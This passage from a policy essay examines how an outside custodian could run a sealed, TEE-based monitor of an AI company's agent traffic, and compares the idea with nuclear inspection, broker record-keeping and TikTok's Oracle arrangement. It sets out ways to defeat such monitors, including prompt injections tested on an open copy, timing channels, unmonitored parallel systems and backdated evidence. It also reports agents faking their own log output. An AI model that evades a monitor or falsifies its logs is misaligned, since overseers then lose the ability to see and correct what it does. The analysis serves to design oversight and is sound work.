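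A developer could abuse this process by trying slightly different corrections until one passed. The prototype's designers therefore propose a public ledger that nobody can edit and that records every appeal, including the rejected ones. Forty rejected attempts on one transcript would look like a search for a way past the monitor, while an occasional successful correction would look normal.

The designers are probably too optimistic about how many disputes the process could settle. They argue that it could settle almost any dispute, because a wrongly accused party must have some evidence that would clear it, and they conclude that the monitor can therefore be more sensitive. But an engineer may have approved the copying in a conversation that nobody recorded. A guilty developer could also add the key to the list of dummy keys after the alert, and the custodian couldn't see that the entry was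 new. To prevent this, the machine would have to accept only evidence that the developer had committed to by hash before the alert.

### What the prototypes have shown

The auditor in a box runs its example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, and outsiders can check that the published software matches the machine's measurement. But the demonstration isn't secure enough for real data, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted. A restart may also erase the plans and data. Nobody with a reason to defeat the system has seriously tried. Sorting one person's chats into work and personal is far easier than judging long transcripts from coding agents.

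In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested a similar idea on software. An AI auditor in a TEE inspected code and could answer questions about it only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron used the published code of 21 computer science papers and treated it as private. The auditor checked five properties, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper, and correctly distinguished the paper's code from code that didn't belong to it.

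This is better evidence that a sealed model can answer useful questions about material the questioner never sees. The design has two versions. One runs a small open-weight model entirely inside the TEE, while the other sends parts of the code to a more capable model outside it, whose provider can read them. In the prototype, the audited party also chooses the outside model and supplies the access key. A custodian could hardly accept that, because the operator would be choosing its own monitor.

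### How much small answers can reveal

A message chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits. An alert with 20 categories and 4 severities has 80 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. The table applies this limit to the running example and adds a third option, in which the machine also releases short excerpts to help the custodian's analysts.

| What leaves the machine | Most that each message can carry | Most in a year |
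|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer a week | 1 bit | 52 bits |
| 100 alerts a day, each with a category and severity | 6.3 bits | About 29 kilobytes |
| Ten 500-token excerpts a month | About 16,000 bits | About 240 kilobytes |

The agents produce about 146 terabytes of text a year, so even the excerpts would reveal only a tiny part of that. No rival could rebuild the codebase or train a model from 240 kilobytes. Limits on output therefore protect well against bulk theft.

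They protect much less against a well-chosen question. The answer to "Did the largest training run fail this month?" takes only one bit but could move a share price. And 52 bits is almost enough to reveal a random eight-character password, if the plan allows questions about the password's characters.

Rowstron points out that someone can extract a secret this way one bit at a time, so his design limits the number of questions. With 40 questions and four possible answers to each, a session can reveal at most:

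40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

A limit of 80 bits per session is too small to let a 256-bit encryption key through. But four sessions could in principle carry 320 bits, so the limit must also apply across sessions.

A minimum group size has a similar weakness. Suppose a custodian asks how many of 100 users mentioned a protest, and then asks the same question about 99 of them. If the count falls by one, the user left out mentioned it. Each answer covers far more than three people, so the filter would release both. To prevent this, the machine has to compare each question with the earlier ones.

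#### Text, timing and the records the machine fetches

A written explanation would help an analyst far more than a category, but it is much harder to control. Duddu and He found that models running in a TEE can still reveal sensitive inputs in their answers. They trained models to resist this and added another model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on general tests. But they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether a paraphrase still revealed sensitive information, so it could have missed the same leaks both times.

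The time of an alert can also carry information. If the machine may send an alert at any minute of the day, a misbehaving model could convey 10.5 bits by choosing among the 1,440 minutes, which is more than the alert itself carries. Releasing alerts only every half hour would reduce this to 5.6 bits but delay some alerts by almost 30 minutes. A related problem is that longer answers take longer to write, which Duddu and He address by making the model always produce the same number of tokens.

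Encryption doesn't hide which records the machine fetches, so if the operator owns the machine, it could see which transcript the machine keeps opening while the custodian investigates a particular agent. Duddu and He avoid this by having the model read the whole database in a fixed order, whatever the question. At the earlier price of $1 per million tokens, reading a month of the running example's traffic this way would cost $3 million. A cheaper precaution would be to have the model read 99 unrelated transcripts along with the one under investigation, for about $100.

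### Who still has power over the machine?

A sealed monitor mainly takes away the operator's control of the configuration. The operator can't secretly raise the threshold or rewrite the instructions, because the measurement or the plan would no longer match what the custodian signed. The operator's other powers depend on who supplies the data, where the machine is located and how the two sides handle updates.

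#### The data

The operator still encrypts the transcripts and can leave some out. Duddu and He's attestations can include a hash of each input, so the custodian could use an independent record of the traffic to check which transcripts the monitor had read. But as Gloria Z points out, whoever hosts the machine could start another sealed system alongside the monitored one, with no monitoring. The monitored system's attestation would remain valid and would not reveal that the other system existed.

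The auditor-in-a-box proposal suggests combining the sealed monitor with visits from an evaluator who has access to the company's systems. The evaluator would decide which questions are worth asking and set up the monitor to answer them, perhaps with one bit a week, then return periodically to check that it was still connected to the live systems and to look for new questions. METR's team at Anthropic could do this without taking any transcripts away.

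#### The building

Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone with physical access to a machine can break the protection of current TEEs. The side that doesn't host the machine therefore has to rely on the other side's honesty.

If the machine is in the custodian's building, the custodian might be able to read the traffic, which the TEE was supposed to prevent. If it is in the operator's building, the operator gains little by reading its own traffic, but it might forge attestations for a monitor that wasn't running or read any instructions that the custodian wanted to keep secret. A cloud company could host the machine instead, although several of the largest ones develop AI models themselves and may be the operator's rivals.

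Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages help deter physical attacks in ordinary commercial settings, but considers such attacks relatively easy for a government that wants to cheat on a treaty. A cage that neither party can open alone may well be enough for a company and an auditor with a contract. Both would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran.

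#### The plug

Whoever runs the building can switch the machine off, though the custodian would notice the missing answers. Losing the machine permanently would be worse. In the auditor in a box, the chip seals the decryption key so that only the same software on the same chip can recover it. This protects the key from theft, but if the chip burned out or somebody destroyed it, nobody could read the encrypted archive. Encrypting every transcript for two machines in different buildings would avoid this, but the second machine would also need protection.

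#### Updates

A new version of the software has a different measurement, so it can't recover a key that the chip sealed to the old version. An ordinary security fix could therefore lock the monitor out of its archive, unless the old version first passes the key to the new one under rules that both sides have signed.

Requiring two signatures also lets either side block a change. The custodian can stop the operator from loosening the monitor, but the operator can refuse an improvement that would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. Gloria Z argues that everyone should treat an old version as insecure as soon as a fix for a known flaw exists, but the old version might keep running while the two sides negotiate.

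The two sides could settle some of this beforehand. For example, they could let the custodian lower the alert threshold alone, within limits, but require both signatures to raise it. Security fixes could take effect automatically unless one side objected within a day.

### Should the operator be able to inspect the monitor?

With an open-weight monitor, the operator can check that the model isn't secretly looking for trade secrets. But the operator can also run an identical copy on its own computers and test attacks on it. It could find a prompt injection (text that tricks the model into following hidden instructions) that works on the copy, then put it in the transcripts.

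A closed monitor is harder to practise against, but the operator then has to trust the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of conflict, in which both sides have secrets to protect, a mutual privacy problem. A closed monitor could be maliciously designed to raise a false alarm whenever the traffic mentioned a particular training method. The developer might win its appeal, but the custodian would already have learned about the method.

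Several compromises are possible:

- **Several open models.** The plan could approve five models and have the machine choose one at random for each transcript. A trick that worked on only one of them would fail 80% of the time, and the monitor would cost no more to run. But some tricks may work on several models.
- **Private filters.** Each side could add its own hidden detector for prompt injections, with permission to read the data but to output only a few bits. The operator couldn't practise against the custodian's detector.
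- **A closed model with a fixed fingerprint.** An independent laboratory could test the model, and the attestation could include a hash of its weights. The operator would then know that the model hadn't changed since the test.
- **A vote.** Five auditors could each supply a closed model, and an alert would leave only if three agreed. One hostile model couldn't send a signal alone, but reading everything five times would cost $500,000 a day in the running example.

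*Auditor in a box* predicts that the risk of being caught and sued by the other side would deter a company from attempting a prompt injection. That seems reasonable for companies, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter an AI agent. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked some of the output in their own logs, so a custodian should expect some attempts to mislead the monitor to come from the agents themselves.

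The fixed output filter is useful with either kind of model because it limits how much even a hostile one can reveal. But it can't make the verdict correct. If a trick makes the model answer "no", the filter will release that answer.

A record might help investigators find such tricks later. In Rowstron's design, a hash chain covers everything the auditor reads, so the audited party can't later deny having supplied a file with hidden instructions. But the detailed log of the auditor's reasoning is encrypted with a key that only the audited party holds. A custodian that suspected a trick would have to ask the audited party to decrypt the log or get a court to compel it to.

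### What sealed monitoring costs

Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model in a TEE added less than 7% to the cost of running it normally. On the running example's $100,000 a day, that would be less than $7,000 a day.

Requesting a hardware attestation for every transcript would be slow and cost extra. Duddu and He instead hash each result and repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole batch. The hardware signs only that final hash. For a daily batch of 100,000 transcripts, a custodian would need 17 other hashes, or 544 bytes, to confirm that a particular result was included.

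The choice of model is a bigger limitation than the overhead. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two services that rent out access to leading models, don't offer sealed inference through their programming interfaces, although both companies sell sealed machines. A custodian could rent such a machine and install an open-weight model, but that monitor might be weaker than the operator's own. The largest models also need many GPUs, and the seal has to cover all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that TEEs on AI chips still need research and development before governments could rely on them to verify compliance.

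### Doing it with mathematics instead of sealed chips

Cryptographers have methods that don't require anyone to trust a chip. In secure multi-party computation, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1982, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Yao's example was two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. If a monitor used this method, the operator's computers would have to take part in every calculation, so the operator could stop the monitor by withdrawing them.

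Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that another has encrypted. If the operator encrypted its transcripts and the custodian ran the monitor on them, only the operator could decrypt the verdict, and it could suppress what it found. In principle, the custodian could instead encrypt the monitor and have the operator run it. Only the custodian could then read the verdict, but it would still depend on the operator to use the right transcripts.

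Both methods are far too slow for this job. Duddu and He report overheads of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic methods of running language models. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 200-token verdict would take more than five and a half hours. Producing one for each of the running example's 100,000 daily transcripts would require about 23,000 such systems running continuously, excluding the time to read the transcripts.

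*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model, with strict limits on its inputs and outputs, as the trusted third party. Cryptography remains practical for narrower tasks. For instance, two AI companies could use it to check whether the same stolen account appeared in both their logs without showing each other the rest.

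*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a design in which the inspector uses hashes and random challenges to pick records, much as with the Oxford network device. The operator then enters those records into a secure facility that produces a report in a format agreed beforehand. For example, each side could run the same calculation on its own computers there, and the facility would release the report only if the results matched. The design relies on neither sealed chips nor slow cryptography, but physical monitoring would have to ensure that nothing but the report left the building.

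Such a facility removes the need to trust a chipmaker's keys, but somebody has to build and guard it, and the computers have to do the work at least twice. That makes it better suited to occasional samples than to 100 billion tokens a day.

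## What happened when other industries gave records or monitoring to outsiders?

Sealed monitors and guarded inspection buildings are still prototypes and plans, but outside custody isn't new. A German company has controlled access to Microsoft's customer data, and American brokers have had to give outsiders access to their records. Nuclear inspectors have put their own cameras inside power plants, and Oracle has hosted TikTok's data and inspected its code. None of these outsiders did quite what the custodian of an AI monitor would do. But each arrangement cost somebody money or exposed somebody's secrets, so they give some idea of how long outside custody lasts under pressure.

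### Microsoft's German data trustee

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency collected through American technology companies. Many European businesses became wary of storing their files with those companies. Microsoft was also fighting a US warrant for a customer's emails on its servers in Ireland.

In November 2015, Microsoft (2015) announced that it would offer its Azure, Office 365 and Dynamics services from two new data centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt. T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, would act as "data trustee" and control all access to customers' data. The news report *Microsoft agrees to store customer data in privacy-minded Germany* (2015) linked the offer to the surveillance scandals. If a US court ordered Microsoft to hand over a German customer's files, Microsoft could reply that it had no way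 to open them. However, Cherry (2015) pointed out in *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns* that no American or European court had tested the idea.

Microsoft built, paid for and operated the data centres, but T-Systems controlled access to them. An article on Microsoft's website explains how this worked. To fix a customer's broken mailbox, for example, a Microsoft engineer had to tell T-Systems why they needed access, to which part of the system and for how long. If T-Systems agreed, it opened only that part and watched the engineer work, and the access expired automatically. The system logged all this where Microsoft couldn't reach it. T-Systems also had to approve visits to the buildings, and it escorted the visitors.

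Microsoft might still have bypassed T-Systems with a false certificate. A certificate is a file that a server uses to prove its identity, so a company that can issue its own could impersonate a server and read the traffic meant for it. An outside certificate authority therefore had to approve every new certificate. The only thing the German data centres shared with the rest of Microsoft's cloud was a small index that directed German customers to the right place to log in.

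Microsoft still wrote the software, decided which features to offer and could end the service. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* suggests that a foreign government could perhaps have compelled Microsoft to add a back door. T-Systems would probably have struggled to find one in an ordinary update. T-Systems also had a commercial interest in the service, because its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, sold it.

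Microsoft stopped taking new customers for its German cloud in August 2018, less than two years after the service opened. Microsoft said that customers' needs had shifted, and that the cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency the company could offer. Petri's *Changes to Azure Germany Operations* adds that a customer already using Azure elsewhere needed a separate account for Germany, which doubled the administrative work. New features also arrived late, and the service cost more.

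Nextcloud quotes a harsher account from the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, in which the service cost 25% more than an ordinary cloud and its servers regularly went down. Customers who connected it to subsidiaries in Asia had delays and crashes. The newspaper's sources put Microsoft's loss at more than €100 million. Nextcloud sells a competing product and the sources are unnamed, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But Microsoft also cited isolation as a reason for closing the service.

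Customers may have needed the trustee more in 2018 than in 2015, because the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in March 2018, confirmed that American warrants could reach data American companies held abroad. Microsoft stopped taking new customers for the trustee service five months later.

The service closed on 29 October 2021, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*. By then Microsoft had opened two ordinary data centre regions in Germany, without a trustee and with what it called "market competitive pricing". Deutsche Telekom's *Data protection and data stewardship in Microsoft online services* says the trustee model is not available for Microsoft's global cloud.

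Microsoft later brought back many of the same controls, but with its own staff instead of T-Systems. In June 2025, it introduced Data Guardian in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*. Microsoft staff living in Europe approve and watch remote access to European systems, and a tamper-evident ledger records each session. These staff could catch a careless engineer, but they would be in a weak position to refuse if their own employer wanted access.

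Independent operation survived where governments required it. The same announcement describes agreements with two companies that would run Microsoft's software in their own clouds. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, serves the French public sector and essential services, and Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, serves the German public sector. Microsoft said that separate systems like these often require duplicate teams and delay access to new technology, including AI. Much the same drawbacks had made the trustee unpopular, but French and German public bodies, unlike most businesses, have to meet formal security requirements.

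The comparison with an AI monitor fails because the trustee's basic task was different. T-Systems had to keep Microsoft out of the data but never had to read it. Its staff judged whether an engineer had a good reason to open a mailbox, which they could do without understanding the emails inside. A custodian in the running example would have to judge the contents of 100,000 transcripts a day.

The isolation problem may also be smaller for AI traffic. T-Systems stood between Microsoft and its customers, so anything that slowed the German cloud also slowed the customers. The German case is therefore evidence mainly against custodians that run the gateway or an inline monitor, not those that only read a copy of the traffic.

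T-Systems' rules for engineers could still be useful with the roles reversed. An operator could give the custodian's analyst access to one flagged transcript for one hour, for a stated reason, and log the visit.

### The outside party in SEC Rule 17a-4

American brokers have to keep business records for years so that regulators can examine them. Since 1997, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 has allowed brokers to keep these records electronically under certain conditions. Originally, the storage had to be "write once, read many", which meant nobody could alter or erase a record.

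A broker that kept records only in electronic form had to name an outside party with access to its storage. The outside party promised in writing to help regulators get the records, and to download them itself if the broker did not. It filed this promise with the broker's examining authority, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's own regulator. The outside party did not monitor the broker and did not have to read the records.

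The broker kept control of the records and decided what went into them. But the outsider also had access to the system, which was full of clients' information, so the broker's secrets were safe only as long as the outsider was careful.

In 2021, the SEC proposed giving the outsider's role to a senior officer of the firm. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), firms had said in an earlier consultation that the requirement for an outsider was outdated and that it "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats." The case for the requirement had probably weakened since the 1990s, when a regulator might have needed a specialist's help to read a firm's disks. A modern firm can export its records in an ordinary format.

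NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, defended the outside party, arguing that a broker has a clear incentive to cooperate when regulators have another way to get the records. A broker with something to hide gains little by stalling if someone else can open the archive. Another defender, 17a-4 LLC, said that its regular meetings brought clients' compliance and technology staff together to check how each client kept its records. 17a-4 LLC earned money from the requirement, but the meetings may have caught some mistakes.

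Since 2023, as a compromise, the SEC has let a broker choose between an outside party and one of its own executives. The executive must be able to provide the records, personally or through staff. When an industry group objected that no senior person at a large firm knows every password, the SEC let the executive appoint up to two deputies and up to three specialists to help. The executive stays responsible whatever those people do.

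The SEC expected some firms to prefer an executive because they didn't want an outsider in their systems. It expected others to keep the outside party because they trusted its security or already paid it to store records.

#### Cheaper storage and a weaker promise

Other changes in the same package reduced costs. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a broker no longer needs unalterable storage if its system keeps a history of every change, complete enough to reconstruct the original record, with the time of each change and, where applicable, the person who made it. Many brokers could therefore use their normal business systems instead of a special archive. SIFMA (2022), the industry group that had complained about the passwords, applauded the SEC for updating a 25-year-old rule.

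The SEC also loosened what it required of cloud companies. Under a separate part of the rule, anyone who stored a broker's records had to promise to give regulators complete copies. Cloud companies said they couldn't promise this because their customers encrypted the files, and one insurance group wrote that many brokers struggled to find a company willing to sign. The SEC replied that a cloud company could still block a broker's access to its own records, so it continued to require a promise. But a cloud company can now agree instead to help regulators "within its ability" and not to obstruct them.

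To use this weaker promise, the broker must be able to open its records without the cloud company's help, including help with decryption. A broker can now store its records on rented machines, keep the decryption keys and name one of its own executives to deal with regulators. No outsider could then read the records without the broker's cooperation.

The SEC could stop requiring brokers to give an outside party access to their archives because it kept much stronger powers. It can examine a broker without the broker's consent, demand records and punish a firm that doesn't produce them. In September 2022, just before it adopted the amendment, it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms that hadn't kept business messages from their staff's personal phones. An outside party with full access to the firms' archives couldn't have supplied those messages, because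 they had never been archived. The same problem arises when an AI company leaves a platform out of the mirrored traffic.

The executive's role doesn't transfer well to a monitor. Regulators usually ask a broker for particular records, often long after the event, and can interpret them without help. A monitor has to find suspicious records that nobody has asked about, perhaps within minutes. An AI company could name an executive to produce transcripts on request, which would be cheap and fairly safe. But the executive could produce only what the company had kept, and the regulator would have to know what to ask for.

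Brokers' records include emails, so the SEC's experience covers sensitive free text. As with the names in the Consolidated Audit Trail, the SEC preferred slower access to the information over creating another store of data that thieves could target. An AI custodian that only investigates past incidents could probably accept that delay, but one that watches live traffic could not.

### Nuclear inspectors' cameras and seals

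The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors can't stay at every plant, so they leave behind the agency's own instruments, which have to work without an inspector for months or even years.

A typical installation combines several kinds of instrument. Cameras photograph places where material could enter or leave. Seals close containers and doors, and some contain a loop of optical fibre and record the time when opening the seal interrupts the light. Other instruments measure radiation, temperature and flow (IAEA, 2016). The instruments compensate for one another's limitations. For example, cameras can detect movement but not whether the moving object is radioactive.

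The IAEA can't assume that the plant's staff, who work around these instruments every day, are honest. The instruments therefore sign their data with secret keys, which lets inspectors detect any later change. Signing doesn't hide the data, so encryption protects it from other readers in transit, though encrypted data can still be false.

A signature proves that a picture came from the camera, but someone could still have put a printed photograph in front of the lens. An inspector who also has an unbroken seal and a steady radiation reading has much more reason to believe the picture. The tool output that agents faked in the Hugging Face incident posed a similar problem.

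#### What leaves the plant

Outside monitoring can involve very little data. In a trial at the Mochovce nuclear plant in Slovakia, cameras took one image every five minutes, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The system sent the images and seal data by satellite once a day. If each image took up 100 kilobytes, a camera's 288 daily images would total about 29 megabytes. The running example's agents produce 400 gigabytes of text a day, almost 14,000 times as much.

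The images are also easy to sort. The IAEA uses still pictures partly because they are easier to process than film. Software picks out the images that show movement, and inspectors decide whether the movement fits what the plant has reported. In a storage hall where nothing should happen for weeks, any movement is unusual. A coding agent's activity has no such simple signal, because the agent may run hundreds of harmless commands in a day and a harmful one may look much like the rest.

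The IAEA's agreements with countries also protect commercial secrets. The standard agreement requires the agency to collect only the minimum information it needs and to take every precaution with industrial secrets. If a country considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors examine the documents on the country's premises. The documents don't have to go to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, as long as they stay available for inspectors to check again. The agency receives bulk data from cameras, while the most valuable secrets stay in the country. Mirroring is almost the reverse, because the secrets are in the bulk data.

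According to IAEA (2015), the agency applied more than 23,000 seals in 2014 and operated more than 2,600 monitoring and measuring systems, including some that inspectors attended in person. It still carried out over 2,700 inspections and similar visits, which took about 13,000 days in the field. Its safeguards work had a regular budget of €131 million, or 38% of the agency's regular budget, plus €31.8 million in extra contributions. Reading the running example's traffic once would cost about $36 million a year, so monitoring a handful of such developers could cost as much as the IAEA's safeguards programme did in 2014.

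#### Sharing an instrument with the watched party

Plants already measure much of what inspectors want to know, such as the weight of a container of uranium. Using the plant's instruments is often cheaper and easier on its staff. It also exposes inspectors to less radiation, because they spend less time installing and servicing equipment.

But sharing instruments can cast doubt on the inspectors' conclusions. A plant operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs may find a way around it, and one who can see the readings can practise diverting material until the readings no longer show it. The IAEA also has to add its own protection to the shared instrument, which can cost more than a separate one would.

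One solution is to split the signal close to the sensor. The plant keeps one branch for its own work, while sealed equipment signs and encrypts the other branch for the inspectors before the plant can change it. Inspectors still depend on the sensor, so they need to test it occasionally with something whose weight or radiation they already know.

An AI operator and a custodian could share a gateway in the same way. The operator would use one branch to run its agents, and the custodian would sign the traffic on the other branch at the gateway. Test requests would serve as the known weight. The traffic would have to split before reaching any setting that could filter it, such as Anthropic's flag.

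These connections are much easier to add before a plant opens. Whitlock (2024) argues that considering inspection during design reduces later rebuilding and makes it easier to share equipment and operating data. Some measures are affordable only if builders include them from the start. Early planning can take considerable government resources, though, as it would for a new data centre with space and cables for a custodian.

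#### When a country stops cooperating

The IAEA's system has run for decades, but the agency can't force a country to leave the cameras on. In December 2002, North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. In February 2021, Iran let some cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings, offering to release them only if sanctions ended. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

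The IAEA knew about each of these steps and reported them to its member governments, so nobody mistook the missing data for a finding of no violations. The right to receive data matters as much as the right to install an instrument, because the inspectors learned nothing from their working cameras while Iran held the recordings.

### Oracle's inspection of TikTok

Of these cases, TikTok is probably the most similar to an AI company. It runs secret, constantly changing software and holds personal data about an enormous number of users. American politicians feared that its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could pass the data to China's government or adjust the recommendation algorithm in that government's favour.

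TikTok responded with a plan called Project Texas, under which it would store US data domestically, create an independent board and let US officials examine its code (Fortune, 2026). The cloud company Oracle would be its partner. TikTok carried out much of the plan without a final agreement with the government, and told a US court in 2024 that it had spent more than $2 billion.

By February 2025, Oracle hosted the protected data and the US recommendation system. But employees of TikTok's own US Data Security division (USDS) controlled access to both, according to TikTok (2025). Data passed in and out through monitored gateways. Oracle and independent inspectors could read the full source code, including the recommendation algorithm, at transparency centres. This protected TikTok's secrets because the inspectors went to the centres to read the code instead of receiving copies.

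ComplexDiscovery reports that the inspectors also had access to production systems, so they could verify that the US app ran the code they had reviewed. Attestation provides a similar check that a sealed monitor is running the reviewed code.

#### The reported gaps

The US government told the court that TikTok's source code contained about 2 billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. Programmers would keep changing the code during the review, so some of Oracle's work would be out of date before it finished.

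People could also bypass the gateways. In January 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that TikTok managers had sometimes told staff to share US data with colleagues at ByteDance outside the official channels. Oracle's control of the servers couldn't stop an authorised employee from copying the data and sending it on.

Project Texas didn't satisfy Congress, which passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The government objected that the arrangement still relied too much on trusting ByteDance, and more spending on Oracle's servers was unlikely to change that. The government didn't have to prove that ByteDance had misused the data.

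#### The inspector becomes an owner

In January 2026, ByteDance completed a deal for a new US joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. Fortune notes that the deal resembles the plan ByteDance had proposed years before. The venture stores US users' data on Oracle's servers, retrains the algorithm on US data, sets the rules for content and continues to earn money for ByteDance.

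According to a notice published by Silver Lake, the venture itself must now continuously review and validate the source code, with Oracle's help. Oracle hosts the data, helps inspect the code and owns part of the venture, which benefits if the inspection goes well. Ownership gives Oracle a stronger reason to find a serious flaw before someone else does, but publishing such a flaw could reduce the value of its stake.

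Four months later, on 29 May 2026, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle's chief executives asking for the contract terms that governed its part in the code review. He wanted to know whether the safeguards were "meaningful or merely cosmetic". If a senator has to ask for these terms, it is hard for outsiders to judge how independent Oracle is.

Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, told PolitiFact that the new arrangement doesn't fully resolve the technical concern, because the code still comes from China even though American data centres host the service.

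A change of custodian can also bring different privacy risks. Keeping TikTok users' data from ByteDance doesn't by itself protect them from the new owners or the American government. Lin, a former technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, points to Oracle's many contracts with US defence and intelligence agencies. He also notes that TikTok's January 2026 privacy policy allows it to collect precise location data in some circumstances, while its 2024 policy said it didn't collect such data.

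Oracle's job differs from an AI custodian's because source code stays the same until someone changes it, so inspectors can approve a version and then check only the changes. An AI agent can behave differently tomorrow with the same code, so approving the software doesn't show whether the agent's actions are safe.

The agents in the running example also produce about five times as much text every day as TikTok's whole codebase contains. Its 2 billion lines come to 20 billion tokens if a line takes about 10 tokens. At the earlier price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could read the codebase once for $20,000, so a review might no longer take three years. But a hidden back door can depend on several harmless-looking pieces of code in different files, and one quick reading could easily miss it.

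### Did independence last once it became costly?

| Watched party and outsider | What the outsider had | What the watched party could still do | What made independence costly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and T-Systems | Keys to customers' data | Write the software and close the service | Duplicate systems, late features and higher prices | Microsoft closed it in 2021 |
| US brokers and their outside parties | Access to stored records | Control what entered the archive | Another party that could leak clients' data | An executive of the firm can now do the job |
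| Countries and the IAEA | Instruments in plants and the data from them | Withhold recordings or remove instruments | Inspections, equipment and intrusion | Still running, though some countries have shut it out |
| TikTok and Oracle | Servers and access to source code | Write the code and, until 2026, control access to data | More than $2 billion, which failed to win political trust | Oracle became a part-owner |

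The IAEA has kept its independence best, because that independence rests on treaties and the member countries share the costs. A power plant can't switch to a cheaper inspector or cancel the cameras because they slow its work. A government can still remove them, but it then has to explain why to other governments. T-Systems had no comparable protection, since it depended on Microsoft continuing a product that customers found expensive and inconvenient, and that Microsoft could end with an announcement.

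The broker rule also had legal force, but the regulator decided that the outsider was no longer worth the risk. That was reasonable because the agency could still examine the firms directly. A government with no power to inspect an AI company's records would lose much more if it let an executive replace the outside custodian.

TikTok's case is harder to interpret because money wasn't the main obstacle. ByteDance kept paying for outside controls, but Congress didn't trust them. The eventual political settlement gave the inspector a share of the business. An AI company that wanted to keep its custodian independent would have to rule out such a stake early, perhaps by barring the custodian from owning its shares or selling it other services.

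Microsoft and the brokers replaced the outsider with a close internal substitute. Microsoft has its own European staff and a tamper-evident ledger, and brokers can use a named executive and a complete history of changes. An AI operator under pressure to cut costs would probably offer much the same controls. They would catch many accidents but do less against a deliberate decision by the operator's management, since the people in charge of the controls would report to that management.

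Four cases can't establish a general rule, and a better German cloud might have survived. Still, the IAEA's approach suggests that outsiders can keep their independence for longer if they collect data that is cheap to review and reveals few secrets. Traffic counts, hashes and alerts about missing data are most like the nuclear instruments. A full copy of agents' transcripts is much harder to justify each time the budget is reviewed, because it contains the operator's secrets and somebody has to keep paying to run a model that reads it.

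## Who could hold the monitor, and what would keep that body independent?

The custodian of an AI monitor would have only its contract and whatever its country's law provides to protect its independence, whereas nuclear inspectors are also backed by treaties. Its independence would therefore depend heavily on what kind of organisation it is. Five kinds seem plausible: a regulator, a commercial auditor, a non-profit evaluator, the cloud company that already hosts the AI system, and a body that AI companies fund together.

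Outsiders do a minority of the work of checking AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published about their models. Developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators had funding from developers they assessed.

### A regulator

Among the candidates, only a regulator can force an operator to cooperate. For example, if the developer of a general-purpose AI model refuses access for an evaluation, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

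Supporters of embedded evaluators sometimes compare them to bank examiners. Government examiners work year-round with the largest American banks, reading internal records and questioning staff. The law restricts what examiners can reveal, so banks can show them secrets.

One objection to the comparison is that bank examiners have legal powers, while evaluators at AI companies work by invitation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports a harsher analogy from critics, who liken letting AI companies write their own rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

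Examiners with legal powers can also fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. A regulator that received every alert from an AI monitor could be just as slow to act.

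Regulators' security is also uneven. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of the largest American banks, disclosed that intruders had read staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. According to Bloomberg, JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sharing some information with it electronically. An AI company would probably react the same way if its regulator leaked transcripts, unless the law required it to keep sending them.

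A regulator can hire the skills it lacks, as the European AI Office does when it pays METR for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. But a regulator is part of the government, so the privacy laws described earlier make it a poor host for a monitor that reads users' conversations. It is a more reasonable host for one that reads the traffic of a developer's internal agents.

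### A commercial auditor

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide its first embedded evaluators, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The evaluators will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

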